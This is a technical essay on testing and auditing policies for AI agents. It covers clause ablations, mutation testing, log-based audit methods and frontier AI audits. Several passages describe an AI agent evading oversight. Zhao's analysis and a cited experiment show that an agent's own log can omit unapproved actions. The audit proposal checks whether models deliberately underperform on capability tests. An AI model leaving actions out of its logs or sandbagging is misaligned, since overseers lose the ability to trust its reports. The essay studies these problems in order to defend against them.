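The effect of a prose policy depends on how a model reads it, so its author has to observe an agent to learn what the policy does. One method is to run the agent through the same scenarios with and without a clause and compare its actions. Gloaguen and colleagues did something similar when they removed the testing instructions from generated files.

Take the refund instruction whose author replaced the undefined word "unusual" with a reference to review criteria that nobody had written. A team could give an agent 100 requests for refunds above $200 under each of three versions of the policy. With invented results:

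| Instruction | Refunds made without asking a manager |
|---|---|
| "Ask a manager before issuing a refund above $200." | 2 of 100 |
| "Ask a manager before issuing a refund that meets the review criteria." | 61 of 100 |
| No instruction | 63 of 100 |

The agent behaves almost as badly with the vague instruction as with no instruction. The vague instruction could still have a modest effect, because a true difference of ten percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance in so few runs. But the team would have good reason to send the edit back.

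An author who knew the scenarios could pass this test by writing a clause that fits only those scenarios, such as "Ask a manager before refunding $450 to a new card." The team should therefore keep some scenarios hidden. It should also measure the conduct the clause is meant to control, since an instruction to greet every customer by name would change the agent's output without preventing any bad refunds.

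If removing a clause changes nothing, the clause may still be useful. The scenarios may never have reached the situation it covers, or the model may already behave correctly without it, in which case the clause protects against a future model that doesn't. Another safeguard may also prevent the same failure.

In AgentCore, an administrator can move an active rule back to log-only mode and count the decisions it would have changed. This count can be misleading when rules overlap. Suppose two rules both refuse refunds above $500. Moving either one to log-only gives a count of zero, because the other still refuses those refunds. Someone who deleted both rules because their counts were zero would let every large refund through. Moving both at once would reveal the mistake, since AWS explains that the service compares each log-only rule with the active rules alone. But neither rule would block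 large refunds during the experiment, so it belongs in a test environment.

The number of runs matters too. If an agent breaks a rule with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible *p*, set that chance to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / n
```

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 runs with no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. An agent that handles 20,000 large refunds a year could still make as many as 200 without approval. If the 300 runs were done without the clause, the same bound means that the clause could prevent violations in at most about 1% of such cases, which may be enough to justify keeping it.

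Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs. At 17 cents a run, the cost per change for Wynter's medium-sized model with the checker, they would cost $510. The formula also requires the runs to be independent. Repeating ten scenarios 30 times each produces 300 runs but little evidence about an eleventh.

### Rules that pass because nothing triggers them

In logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. The statement "if a refund exceeds $1,000, a manager has approved it" is therefore true of any log without refunds above $1,000, even if managers never approve anything. Engineers in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property, call this a vacuous pass.

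A vacuous pass can hide a serious mistake. This invented check on a refund log expects amounts in cents:

```
for each refund in the log:
    if amount > 100000:            # $1,000 in cents
        require manager_approval
```

The log records refunds in dollars, so a refund of $4,000 appears as 4000. The check passes all 1,840 refunds in the log, including twelve above $1,000 that no manager approved.

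Software can detect this by replacing Y with something impossible, such as 1 = 2, and running the check again. The altered check should fail if any refund meets the condition, so if it passes, none did and the original pass was meaningless. With a log, it is simpler to count how often X happened, which here is 0 times in 1,840.

The solver's test for rules that allow nothing serves the same purpose for enforced rules. In an example from Torlak, a policy lets users of a learning site take introductory computer science courses. The solver finds a request that the policy allows, in which a user named Alice takes a course called Lean 101.

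In an example from AWS, one rule permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers, while another forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Each rule looks reasonable alone, but the `forbid` rule takes precedence, so the first rule never allows a refund.

One case of X is enough to clear a finding of vacuity. Whoever wrote the faulty refund check could process one approved test refund of $150,000. The check would then have something to examine, but it would still ignore every real refund between $1,000 and $100,000. Reporting the number of cases, here one in 1,841 refunds, would make the trick easier to spot. A low count is not always a fault, though, because an instruction about what to do after a data breach should rarely apply.

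### Planting faults to test the checks

Before relying on a set of tests, a team can plant faults in a policy and see which the tests catch. Programmers call this mutation testing, and Betka and Wagner used an extreme form of it to search for pseudo-tested methods.

Suppose a rule refuses refunds above $200 unless a manager has approved them. The team has two tests: an unapproved refund of $30 should go through, and an unapproved refund of $450 should not. It plants five faults, one at a time, and runs the tests on each faulty version. It then adds tests for refunds of exactly $200, which should go through, and $201, which should not:

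| Planted fault | Tests at $30 and $450 | With tests at $200 and $201 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule | Caught | Caught |
| Log large refunds instead of refusing them | Caught | Caught |
| Raise the limit to $2,000 | Caught | Caught |
| Raise the limit to $400 | Missed | Caught |
| Refuse refunds of exactly $200 as well | Missed | Caught |

These tests take almost no time when software enforces the rule. When the rule is prose, an agent has to run each test, probably several times. Running four tests on each of five faults, with 20 repetitions, would take 400 runs.

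A team that wants a high score can plant only crude faults, such as deleted rules. It can also dismiss the faults its tests miss by arguing that they make no difference, which is sometimes true. For example, if a shop refunds only whole dollars, "above 200" and "at least 201" are the same rule, and no test can distinguish them. For Cedar rules, the team could settle the question with a version comparison if the input type allows only whole numbers.

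The method works on policy checkers too. A team could take a sound refund policy and make three damaged copies: one that sends difficult cases to a disbanded team, one that raises the approval limit from $200 to $20,000, and one that replaces the error procedure with filler. If a linter passes all three, its approval of another policy is no evidence that the policy lacks these faults. The team could run this experiment in an afternoon, without an agent.

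### Separating the reading from the verdict

Filler is hard to catch with fixed patterns, and a language model that judges the whole policy may be inconsistent. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a compromise in which a model reads the text and ordinary logic determines whether it passes. The system checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's negotiating guidelines, so it applies to agent policies only by analogy.

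When a company sets up the system, a model converts each guideline into a logical rule and a set of true-or-false questions. Under one rule, if a contract protects information disclosed orally and requires someone to confirm it in writing, the deadline for confirming should be no more than ten days. To review a contract, a model reads the relevant clause and answers questions such as whether it covers oral disclosures and whether the deadline is within ten days. Logic software then combines the answers. If the clause allows 30 days, the software reports a problem and shows the text each answer is based on.

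The researchers tested each rule by rewriting an acceptable passage so that it broke the guideline. If the system missed the planted fault, a model revised the rule or its questions. This method tests whether each rule can detect a violation, but not whether it wrongly flags acceptable text.

The evaluation compared 95 guidelines with five contracts, which gave 475 decisions for the company's legal team to verify. With GPT-4.1 answering the questions, PolicyGuard was right in 93.4% of cases, compared with 75.8% when the same model judged compliance directly. Calling everything compliant would have been right 86.5% of the time, so high accuracy is easy to reach here. On F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed violations and false alarms, PolicyGuard got 73.7 and the best of four prompting methods got 42.9.

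Clearer rules produced part of the gain. When the researchers gave the model their rewritten rule along with the original guideline, the accuracy of its direct judgements rose from 76.1% to 84.4%. The remaining nine points came from the rest of the system, which includes both the separate questions and the logic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the logic.

PolicyGuard was also more consistent, giving the same answer in all ten repeated runs for 97% of the decisions. That makes a gate more predictable, but a badly worded question can produce the same wrong answer every time.

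An organisation could use the same division of labour to check a refund agent's error procedure:

```
A: Does the text say what to do when a payment fails?     (model)
B: Does it name a team to receive unresolved cases?       (model)
C: Is that team in the current staff directory?           (lookup)

Pass only if A and B and C are all true.
```

Filler would fail A, and a policy that names a disbanded team would fail C. The author would also learn which answer caused the failure, which is fairer than an unexplained rejection. But somebody has to write and test the questions for every rule and pay for the model to answer them. An author could still pass with "Retry twice, then send the case to the finance team", even if the finance team had never agreed to handle such cases.

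### Claims that records can settle

Checking whether the finance team deals with those cases means looking at what happens in operation. Organisations make many claims like this, for example that a person approves every external email an agent sends. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but doesn't specify which records would show whether such a claim is true.

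Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a chapter from October 2026, borrows a method from financial auditing. A claim is auditable only if someone specifies four things before the check begins:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and period that the claim covers
- the records needed to settle it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

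The verdict can be that the records support the claim, that they contradict it, or that the claim can't be decided because a necessary record is missing. A claim like "Our agent is safe" can be rejected without reading any logs, because it doesn't specify a policy, a period or any records.

In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March met a particular policy. The policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand. Three systems keep separate logs: the agent, a server that issues approvals, and a mail gateway that every external email must pass through. An auditor examines four emails:

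| What the auditor finds | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|
| All three logs agree, and the server recorded an approval before the email went out | Meets the policy |
| The agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window, but the server's complete log has no approval | Breaks the policy |
| No surviving log contains an approval, but the server lost its records for that hour | Undecidable |
| The gateway delivered an email that is missing from the agent's log, and a person may have used the same account | Undecidable |

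The email with only a chat confirmation is enough to contradict the firm's claim about March. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery in a complete gateway log to an approval.

Zhao proves that the agent's own log can never provide this support. Two different versions of March could produce the same log. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out of the log. Any method that reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both versions, and "supported" would be wrong in the second. Digital signatures don't help, because they protect the entries in a log without showing that none are missing.

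Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain, which links the entries so that later edits become visible, flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

Zhao has not tested the full method on a real agent. The proofs assume that independent systems record everything accurately, and that the team under audit may omit actions but never invents them. The method requires the organisation to route important actions through a second system and store that system's records, which may contain personal data.

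An operator can still satisfy the definition by choosing a convenient claim. The claim about March covers only emails with attachments, so an agent could paste a confidential document into the body of an email without affecting the verdict. The approvals may also be a formality, since no log can show what the approver understood.

### What Microsoft's evidence mode verifies

Microsoft's toolkit collects a more limited type of evidence. The basic mode of `agt verify` looks only for installed components, but the evidence mode reads a file that the running deployment produces. According to Microsoft's *Compliance Verification & Attestation*, the file records:

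- which policy files the deployment loaded
- whether they contain a deny rule or deny by default
- which tools the agent has
- where the audit log goes
- the state of the agent's identity
- the versions of the installed packages

With a strict option, the command fails if this evidence is missing or "weak", a word the tutorial doesn't define.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that a developer can install the toolkit and forget to load any policies. The toolkit then allows every action, while its dashboard still shows the agent as "governed". The basic mode would give this deployment an A, but the evidence mode should reveal that no policies are loaded.

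However, everything on the list describes the deployment's setup. The file doesn't list the agent's actions or the toolkit's decisions, so it could not support a claim that the agent made no unapproved refunds in March. The deployment also writes the file about itself, and the tutorial doesn't mention comparing the file with an independent record.

Microsoft calls the resulting report "signed", but the protection the tutorial explains is a hash, a fingerprint computed from the report's contents. Anyone who alters the report can compute a new hash to match, so the hash reveals the change only if someone has kept the original hash elsewhere.

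An author could probably satisfy the requirement for a deny rule with this:

```yaml
- name: deny-unused-tool
  condition:
    field: tool_name
    operator: in
    value: [launch_satellite]
  action: deny
```

The deployment would truthfully record a deny rule for a tool the agent does not have. Replaying old requests would expose the rule, because it would change no decisions.

Other parts of the toolkit do record individual actions. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) describes a feature that reconstructs which rules the toolkit applied to an action and the result of each. But the software that produces this log runs in the same process as the agent, so the log isn't an independent record in Zhao's sense.

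The log also omits information that a signature can't supply. Microsoft explains that the log records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action achieved its purpose. The toolkit evaluates each action separately, so an agent allowed to read the customer database and post to Slack could post the whole customer list there without breaking a rule.

### Comparing an agent's conduct with its privacy policy

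Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AUDAGENT*, compare an agent's actions with a written policy while the agent is working. The policy in this case is a privacy policy, which tells users what personal data a service collects and shares. AudAgent works in three steps:

1. Several language models separately convert the privacy policy into structured entries, and a vote settles their disagreements. Each entry covers the type of data, when the service collects it, why it uses it, who receives it and how long it keeps it.
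2. Software on the user's own device searches for sensitive data in what the agent receives and sends.
3. A checker compares each use of that data with the entries, and displays possible violations in the user's browser.

Setting up the monitoring takes most of the effort, since the models have to read each privacy policy only once. But the tool observes only the data that passes through the agent, so it can't directly see how long outside services keep what they receive. It also assumes that those services follow the expected protocols.

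Zheng and colleagues found that many privacy policies had no explicit safeguards for highly sensitive data such as US Social Security numbers. Many agents, including some that used Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, did not refuse to process such data through outside tools. An agent can therefore follow its privacy policy and still handle data dangerously. AudAgent blocks these uses even when the privacy policy permits them, so it also applies a standard from outside the policy.

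For less sensitive data, a company could clear a violation by changing what it promises. Suppose AudAgent reports that a shopping agent has sent a customer's email address to an analytics service. The company could stop sending the address, or it could make this edit:

```diff
-We share your email address only with our payment provider.
+We share your email address with our payment provider and other partners.
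```

If a company edited its privacy policy to permit what its agent already does, the agent would comply without any change in its behaviour. To catch such edits, an auditor could check the agent against both the old and new versions of the policy and ask the company to explain any behaviour that violates only the old one.

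## Managing exceptions, false positives and human review

If a checker blocks every policy with an open finding and allows no exceptions, an author who thinks a finding is wrong can only reword the policy until it passes, and nobody learns of the disagreement. Almost all the evidence on how to avoid this comes from code linters and a proposal for auditing AI companies, so it applies to agent policies by analogy.

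The earlier model of cosmetic fixes suggests how easy exceptions must be to get. In that example, filler took 0.1 hours to write, and the author lost 20 hours if someone caught it. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected time spent is 0.1 + 0.05 × 20, or 1.1 hours. An author who can get an exception in ten minutes saves time by asking for one, but an author who has to prepare for a committee meeting will probably write the filler.

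The drawback of easy exceptions is that an author with a real problem can request one instead of fixing it. The problem then stays in the policy, but a colleague can find it in the list of exceptions, where it would not appear if the author had used filler to pass the check.

### What an exception should record

A useful exception gives a reason, an owner, a narrow scope and an expiry date. This invented one concerns the refund instruction with the undefined word "unusual":

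```yaml
- finding: undefined-term
  text: "Ask a manager before issuing an unusual refund."
  reason: >
    Managers want the agent to ask whenever it is in doubt.
    A fixed dollar limit let too many odd cases through.
  owner: priya.nair
  expires: 2027-03-01
```

A checker that tests only whether the four fields are present would accept this one as well:

```yaml
- finding: all
  text: "*"
  reason: Accepted per business requirements.
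  owner: platform-team
  expires: 2099-12-31
```

The reason for an exception is the hardest field to check. open-nudge's *noqaexplain* is a linter that requires programmers to justify every rule they tell another linter to ignore. *Add unexplained-noqa rule* (tjkuson, 2023) proposed a similar rule for Ruff, Astral's Python linter. The rule checks only that a comment exists, so "needed" would pass as easily as the proposal's example, "Check for empty string, not just falsiness", which is a real explanation. A more specific question, such as what would have to change for the finding to matter, is harder to answer with a stock phrase.

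Software can check more about an exception's owner. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a check that looks up whether an employee named in a code comment still works there. The same lookup would reject an owner listed as `platform-team` and anyone who has left. If the listed owner is Priya Nair, the lookup would not show that she knows about the exception, so the system should also ask her to confirm it.

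Setting an exception's scope is partly a technical problem. TikTok engineers designing a way to suppress old warnings from ESLint, a popular JavaScript linter, found that suppressing a rule for a whole file let new violations through. Line numbers were too unreliable because they changed whenever someone merged other work. For a prose policy, the record can quote the exact sentence, as in the first example, and the exception can lapse if anyone edits that sentence. The drawback is that correcting a typo also ends the exception.

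An author can renew an expiry date as thoughtlessly as a review date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, suggests tying approval to conditions as well as time. Each certificate would list the facts it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would become invalid if one of them changed materially. An exception that lets an agent go without an error procedure because the agent can only read data could likewise end when someone gives it a tool that can write data.

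### Finding and limiting old exceptions

Many exceptions stay in place after they are no longer needed. In Hu and colleagues' study, half of the Python suppressions hid no current warning. Pylint's *Messages control* explains that suppressions can also become useless as Pylint's developers remove its false positives.

The main linters can report unused suppression comments, but their defaults differ. Pylint's report is off by default, and even when a team turns it on, it does not make a run fail unless the team adds a further option, according to Pylint's *useless-suppression / I0021*. ESLint reports unused suppression comments as warnings by default, according to ESLint's *Configuration Files*, and a team can raise them to errors. A team can also make ESLint ignore all comments that would change a rule, but this blocks legitimate exceptions as well as abuse. Ruff reports unused suppressions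 under rule RUF100. Astral's *The Ruff Linter* gives one command that adds this rule to a run and another that deletes the unused comments automatically.

A comment that suppresses every rule in a file also suppresses RUF100, Ruff's check for unused suppressions, so RUF100 cannot detect when these broadest suppressions are unused. Ruff's *Fix RUF100 to detect unused file-level noqa directives with specific codes* explains this behaviour, which its developer considered intended.

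A team could find the unused exceptions in any policy checker by running it with all exceptions turned off and listing those that match no finding. Someone can then delete them. This won't identify a bad exception that is still in use, because an exception hiding a real problem does match a finding. Somebody has to read the active exceptions to catch those. Pylint has an optional message that lists them, and Marek (2014), in *How to detect unused PyLint declarations*, recommended checking it occasionally because developers tend to "paper over" warnings they don't understand.

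Limits can stop the total from growing. Since 2025, ESLint has let a team that adopts a new rule suppress all existing violations at once and enforce the rule on new code. ESLint's *introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) shows the file that makes this possible, which holds a count for each rule in each source file:

```json
"src/file2.js": {
  "no-unused-expressions": { "count": 2 }
}
```

`file2.js` has two suppressed violations, so a third would exceed its limit. According to ESLint's *Bulk Suppressions*, if a programmer fixes one of the two, ESLint reports an error until someone runs a command to lower the limit. The limit can therefore fall as people fix old problems, and it rises only if someone deliberately suppresses more.

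The file stores only the number of violations, so a programmer who fixes one and adds a worse one stays within the limit. Some users also disliked having a run fail because they had improved the code. ESLint's developers responded by adding an option that lets the run pass with outdated counts (ESLint, 2025). A team that uses this option and never lowers the counts leaves room for new violations.

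A cap on policy exceptions would also raise a fairness problem. If a department is allowed ten exceptions and already has ten, the next person who needs one has to disguise their disagreement with the policy, however good their reason. A safer rule would require a second person to approve each exception above the cap.

### How Google decided which checks to keep

An organisation needs fewer exceptions if its checks are rarely wrong. Google's programmers see linter findings in the tool where colleagues review each proposed change. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes two buttons next to each finding. The reviewer can click "Please fix" to ask the author for a correction, and either the reviewer or the author can click "Not useful" to send a report to the team responsible for the check. If a check gets more than one "Not useful" click for every ten "Please fix"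 clicks, Google disables it until the team improves it. In January 2018, "Please fix" received more than 5,000 clicks a day and "Not useful" about 250.

Google counts a finding as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it. A correct finding therefore counts if the developer misunderstands it and does nothing, while a mistaken one doesn't if it prompts a worthwhile tidy-up. The article explains that developers act on the error rate they perceive, whatever the tool's makers think. It says the reasons engineers ignore such tools include distrust caused by false positives, warnings they can't understand or act on, fixes that take too much effort and bugs that never occur in practice.

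The button was useful even when the people clicking it were wrong. One check reported calls that passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a programmer used the button to complain that the number of values was correct. The check was always right, because the function accepted only the placeholder `%s` and the programmer had used others. The team added that fact to the warning message, and the complaints stopped. Without the button, those programmers might have kept rewriting their code until the warning went away.

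Of the policy smells that dos Santos and colleagues studied, only lint leakage would meet a 10% limit on false positives. On manual review, 6% of its detections were false positives, compared with 13% for blind references, 17% for skill leakage and 43% for contradictions. Policy authors might still find some of the other checks useful.

Google's effective false-positive rate can be misleading when authors make cosmetic fixes. Suppose a linter reports 100 undefined terms. Authors define 60, replace 32 with vaguer phrases that the linter accepts, and ignore 8. If the organisation counts every edit as positive action, the rate is 8% and it keeps the check, even though 40 of the 100 findings led to no improvement in the policies. The measure is more reliable when people can ignore a finding, as they often can in code review, than when they must act on it to pass a gate.

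A single limit also doesn't account for the harm a missed problem could do. Astral deliberately biases Ruff's security rules towards false positives and recommends the whole category for projects where security is critical. A team could reasonably do the same when checking a policy for leaked keys, since dismissing a false alarm takes a minute and a real leak could be very expensive.

### What has changed since Google's account

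Google does not seem to have published newer figures. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, a 2026 survey, still cites the 10% limit and describes it as roughly the level above which developers dismissed or disabled Google's checks.

Tools for reducing false alarms have improved. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study in a large company's setting, the best method used a language model to sort real warnings from false ones with 93% to 94% accuracy. Its recall, the share of relevant cases it identified, was still below the 90% that companies expect. The researchers conclude that it could replace at least one round of manual review but not all of them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites similar evidence that coding agents can remove most false alarms from security linters but may also dismiss real vulnerabilities.

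Coding agents now receive many of the findings that people used to read. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested whether linters' warnings could guide models towards safer code. Among working programs, the warnings identified the insecure ones barely better than chance. In one benchmark, the security linter Semgrep flagged only 32.4% of the exploitable applications that a DeepSeek model wrote. The researchers point out that a false alarm can lead the model to change working code without making it more secure.

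Google's measure of false positives is even less reliable when agents handle the findings. A programmer who gets a pointless warning can ignore it or click "Not useful", but an agent told to fix every finding will probably edit the file, so the check would appear to have almost no false positives. An organisation that lets agents clear policy findings should also let them dispute findings, and have a person check a sample of the disputes.

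### Reviewing edits at random

Software can't recognise every cosmetic fix, and few organisations can afford to have a person read every edit. Random review is a compromise. If each edit has an independent 10% chance of review, an author who makes five cosmetic fixes has at least one reviewed with this probability:

```
1 − 0.9^5 = 41%
```

Being reviewed is not the same as being caught. A reviewer who sees a tidy paragraph about error handling may approve it without checking whether the team it names exists. If reviewers recognise half of the cosmetic fixes they see, each one has a 5% chance of detection:

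| Share of reviewed cosmetic fixes that reviewers recognise | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|
| All | 41% |
| Half | 23% |
| One in five | 10% |

In the earlier cost example, filler saved the author time as long as the chance of detection was below 24.5%. To reach that level, the organisation would have to review 49% of edits if reviewers recognise half of the filler they see, but only about 25% if they recognise nearly all of it. Helping reviewers recognise filler can therefore roughly halve the number of reviews needed. A reviewer should at least see the original finding next to the old and new text, and preferably the result of a behavioural test.

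The 41% chance also depends on how the organisation draws its sample. If it picks 10% of files instead of 10% of edits, and all five fixes are in one file, the chance that anyone sees them falls to 10%. The average number of fixes reviewed is the same, but a reviewer who opens the file sees all five together and may notice the pattern.

Reviewers also reject good edits. Suppose authors make 1,000 edits, of which 200 are cosmetic, and reviewers read a random 100, which takes 25 hours at 15 minutes each. That sample would contain about 20 cosmetic edits and 80 sound ones. If reviewers recognise 10 of the cosmetic edits and wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones, 4 of their 14 rejections (29%) are mistakes. Authors should therefore be able to respond to a rejection before it has consequences, and the first consequence should be to redo the edit, since haste or a misread message can produce the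 same text as evasion.

A team could review every change that gives an agent more access and a sample of the other changes. It should still review some trivial-looking edits at random, or authors will learn which kinds of edits nobody reads.

### Gates and advice

The case for gates is that people ignore advice. In 2006, Google put findings from the bug-finding tool FindBugs on a dashboard, but few programmers used it because it was outside their normal work. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 of the tool's warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640. The team behind another tool found that programmers ignored warnings from the compiler, the program that prepares code to run, so the team began turning such checks into errors that stopped the build.

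Google could do this without much resentment because the team corrected every existing violation in the company's code before a check became an error, and sent the corrections to the affected teams for approval. In a survey of developers who received such corrections, 57% were pleased, 41% were neutral and 2% objected. Google also required a blocking check to be easy to understand, to flag problems that were easy to fix and concerned correctness instead of style, and to have no effective false positives. Checks shown only in code review could have an effective false positive rate of up to 10%.

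The documentation for an older version of ESLint similarly recommends warnings for new rules and for rules that might give false positives and need a person's judgement. By either standard, a misspelt action in an agent policy should block deployment, but an undefined term should not.

A gate is unfair to an author when it blocks a sound policy on the day it is due. It can also create work without notice. When Ruff's July 2026 release increased the number of rules active by default from 59 to 413, automated jobs run by the developer Simon Willison began to fail. He had not pinned his projects to a specific version of Ruff, as he explains in *Ruff v0.16.0* (Willison, 2026). A policy team should pin the version of its checker and try new rules as warnings first. Advice is unfair to conscientious authors, who do work that their colleagues skip, and everyone has to spend time reading it.

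A gate can instead require the author to respond to a finding before deployment, either by changing the policy or by filing an exception. Nobody can overlook the finding, and an author who disagrees with it has no need to hide it. For dangerous settings, such as an agent with access to every tool, the organisation could still require a second person to approve the exception before deployment.

### What authors should know in advance

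Published checks let an author see what is wrong and fix it without asking anyone, but they also show how much filler will pass. Brundage and colleagues favour private tests for AI companies. They propose that auditors work in secure environments where the company can't observe the tests, and that companies agree not to keep the test questions or train models on them. Auditors could also plant canary data, distinctive entries that later reveal whether a model has trained on the test.

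Keeping tests completely secret would be unfair to policy authors, because someone whose policy fails an unexplained test can't correct the policy or contest the result. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. A team that has 200 hidden scenarios and shows five new ones to each author who fails will run out after 40 failures.

The organisation can publish the requirement and hide only the test scenarios. Authors would know that the agent must refer refunds above $200 to a manager, but not that one scenario involves a customer who asks for three refunds of $150. After a failure, the author sees the scenario and the team replaces it. This takes more work than maintaining a fixed public list, so it makes sense mainly for rules that prevent serious harm.

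Authors should also know why a rule exists. A policy standard could include both of these lines:

```
Rule:    An agent that can delete records must have an escalation rule.
Purpose: When deletion is in doubt, someone with authority to decide
         gets the question in time to answer it.
```

The linter enforces the first line. A reviewer can use the second to reject an escalation rule that sends cases to a disbanded team, and the author will have had fair warning. Reviewers may disagree about what the purpose requires, a problem shared by broad principles in law. The organisation could have two reviewers judge the same 20 edits independently and clarify the wording wherever they differ. That takes time, and each later decision will also take longer than it would under a fixed rule. But fixed rules can be unfair too, because they reject a sound policy with an unusual layout and pass an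 empty one with the expected headings.

### What deeper access adds

Brundage and colleagues' proposal, from January 2026, shows how much a verdict depends on what the examiner can see. It defines four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI companies, those whose systems are among the most capable. The cost estimates are, by the proposal's own account, very uncertain:

| Level | Access | Can detect | Can miss | Cost |
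|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries to the model and a few internal documents, over weeks | Glaring gaps between stated policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews, over months | Selective reporting; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
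| 3 | Full access to models and authority to examine anything, over years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion or compromised monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks of hardware and logs, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The step from the first level to the second matters most for policy checking, because second-level auditors no longer rely mainly on what the company tells them. They rerun some of the company's own tests, compare its decision records with its rules, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. A linter that reads a policy file has less evidence than a first-level auditor, who can at least query the model. But a company reviewing its own refund agent already has the logs and the staff,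 so it can get some second-level evidence in an afternoon.

Broader access also helps prevent a company from submitting only its most favourable systems for review. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about a company's best-known product and miss an internal tool with wider permissions. Similarly, a team could perfect the policy for its public chatbot but leave the agent that processes refunds unreviewed.

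The proposal assumes that companies will optimise for the audit, and it includes several defences besides private tests. Auditors would choose their own measures and could widen the investigation as they learned more, because a narrow scope lets a company meet a commitment in form only. They would check whether models deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. At the highest levels of assurance, they would also sample logs at random and use protected channels for whistleblowers. The proposal also recommends looking for ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they examine.

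Such powers could be unfair to a company, so it would get a chance to correct factual errors in the draft. The final record would include its objections where appropriate, and an arbitrator could settle disputes. Access could also expose trade secrets, which is one reason for the secure environments.

None of this shows that the audits would work. The proposal rates the first level as achievable when it was written, with early pilots complete, and the top two levels as not yet feasible. Many of its contributors belong to organisations that assess AI systems and could gain work if companies adopted it.

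One of its rules would be easy to adopt. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors already do. Zhao's method would classify a claim as undecidable when a necessary record is missing, which is accurate but gives a careless team little reason to keep records. An organisation could accept that result when a server has failed, but count the claim as unsupported when the team has declined to produce the log.
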